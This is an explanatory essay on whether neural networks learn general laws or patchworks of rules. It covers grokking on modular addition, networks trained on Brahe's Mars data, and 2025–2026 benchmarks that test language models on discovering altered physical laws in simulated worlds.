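Freeborn gives three reasons why a network may learn a patchwork instead of a single rule. First, a large network can learn a patchwork because it is flexible enough to fit even random labels perfectly. Second, a patchwork is easier to find because training proceeds by small improvements. Third, once a patchwork predicts well, nothing in the training pushes the network to replace it with a single rule.

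Networks can move beyond memorising their training examples. Freeborn trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got nearly all of those right while failing on the rest, as a lookup table would. Much later in training, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose sharply to almost 100%, and its internal scores came to depend mainly on the sum of the two numbers. The training penalised large connection strengths, which favours simple solutions. Without the penalty, networks like this one go on memorising indefinitely.

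He also trained two networks on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars, the data that Kepler used. One fitted a smooth curve to the recorded positions in the sky. The other had ellipses built in and only had to find the right one. Its ellipse had an eccentricity (a measure of how far an ellipse departs from a circle) of 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. Freeborn concedes that whoever built in the ellipses deserves much of the credit. Liu and colleagues gave their networks far less help, since smooth coordinates, noisy training and a short memory don't specify ellipses or forces.

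A sceptic would say that "fractured understanding" is not understanding at all. Some researchers whom Vafa and colleagues cite concluded in 2024 that the Othello network had learned a "bag of heuristics", rules of thumb with no coherent model behind them. Others found the same in language models doing arithmetic. Freeborn himself discusses an experiment in which Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of neural networks, trained a network to repeat whatever number it received. After training on only even numbers, the network could repeat other even numbers nearby but gave nonsensical answers for odd ones.

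The two sides disagree more about what "know" means than about the networks. Freeborn seems right that a network understands something about orbits, because a lookup table could not have predicted the orbits of planets in new solar systems. But the sceptic has the stronger case that the network does not know the law of gravity. A law is compact and holds across many cases, so a network that needs a separate rule for each kind of case has not captured it, even if each rule fits well.

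His hypothesis is also hard to refute, because he claims only that networks *often* end up this way. His more useful claim is that the form of the data and the pressures of training determine whether a network finds the general rule. The orbit experiments support this.

### Models that run their own experiments

These networks are far from the limit of what AI can do. Most are small, and they learned only from orbits, moves or sums. Newton's law appears many times in a large language model's training data, so the question for such a model is whether it can recognise where a law applies, or find one that no textbook contains.

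Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of this in 2025 with o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. The models' estimates of the force at the other times were mostly poor, so storing the law of gravity had not been enough to make them apply it.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lets language models experiment in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, such as forces that periodically reverse or invisible particles that pull on visible ones. A model chooses where to place test particles and how fast they start, sees noisy records of their paths, and can revise its ideas over several rounds. It must then submit a program that predicts new paths and an explanation in words. To pass, the program's prediction error must be below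 10%, and the explanation must score at least 90% on a rubric written by experts and applied by another language model.

The best of the 11 models passed about half the worlds. The models consistently failed where they had to infer something hidden, such as an extra dimension. The model with the most accurate predictions was not the one with the best explanations, and it gained less from additional experiments. Wiemann and colleagues take this as a sign that it was fitting the data without revising its account of the world. Large models can therefore also have Kepler's predictive success without Newton's understanding. But here the model's law is written out as a program that anyone can run and a sentence that anyone can check, so nobody has to search the model's activity for it.

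Those models had been told to look for a law. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) told 12 models only to explore a simulated room with balls and boxes, where they could push and throw things and build simple instruments. One law of physics was different in 14 of the 15 versions of the room. A discovery counted only if the model stated the altered law correctly and its experiments supported its report.

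GPT-6-Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models made none. Its rate rose to 28.6% when Yang and colleagues told it that the laws might be different and gave it a clue. The rate fell to 4.8% when it could not build instruments. In one room, a force drove a red ball north but paused for a while whenever the model pushed something. GPT-6-Astra noticed the ball restarting, postponed its planned experiment and measured the delay. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and carried on with its plan.

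Claude Opus 5 stated the correct law in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. The check is strict because it requires support for every claim in a report, and another OpenAI model judged the reports. Still, a correct law that the experiments don't support may just be a good guess.

GPT-6-Astra had the opposite problem. The judge found 97.6% of its reports well supported but only 19% of them correct about the law. The reports often contained sound observations, or part of the law, and left the rest unresolved. In a room where red balls attracted one another, one report established that the balls the model had tested did so, but not how the pull changed with distance or whether other red balls would behave the same way.
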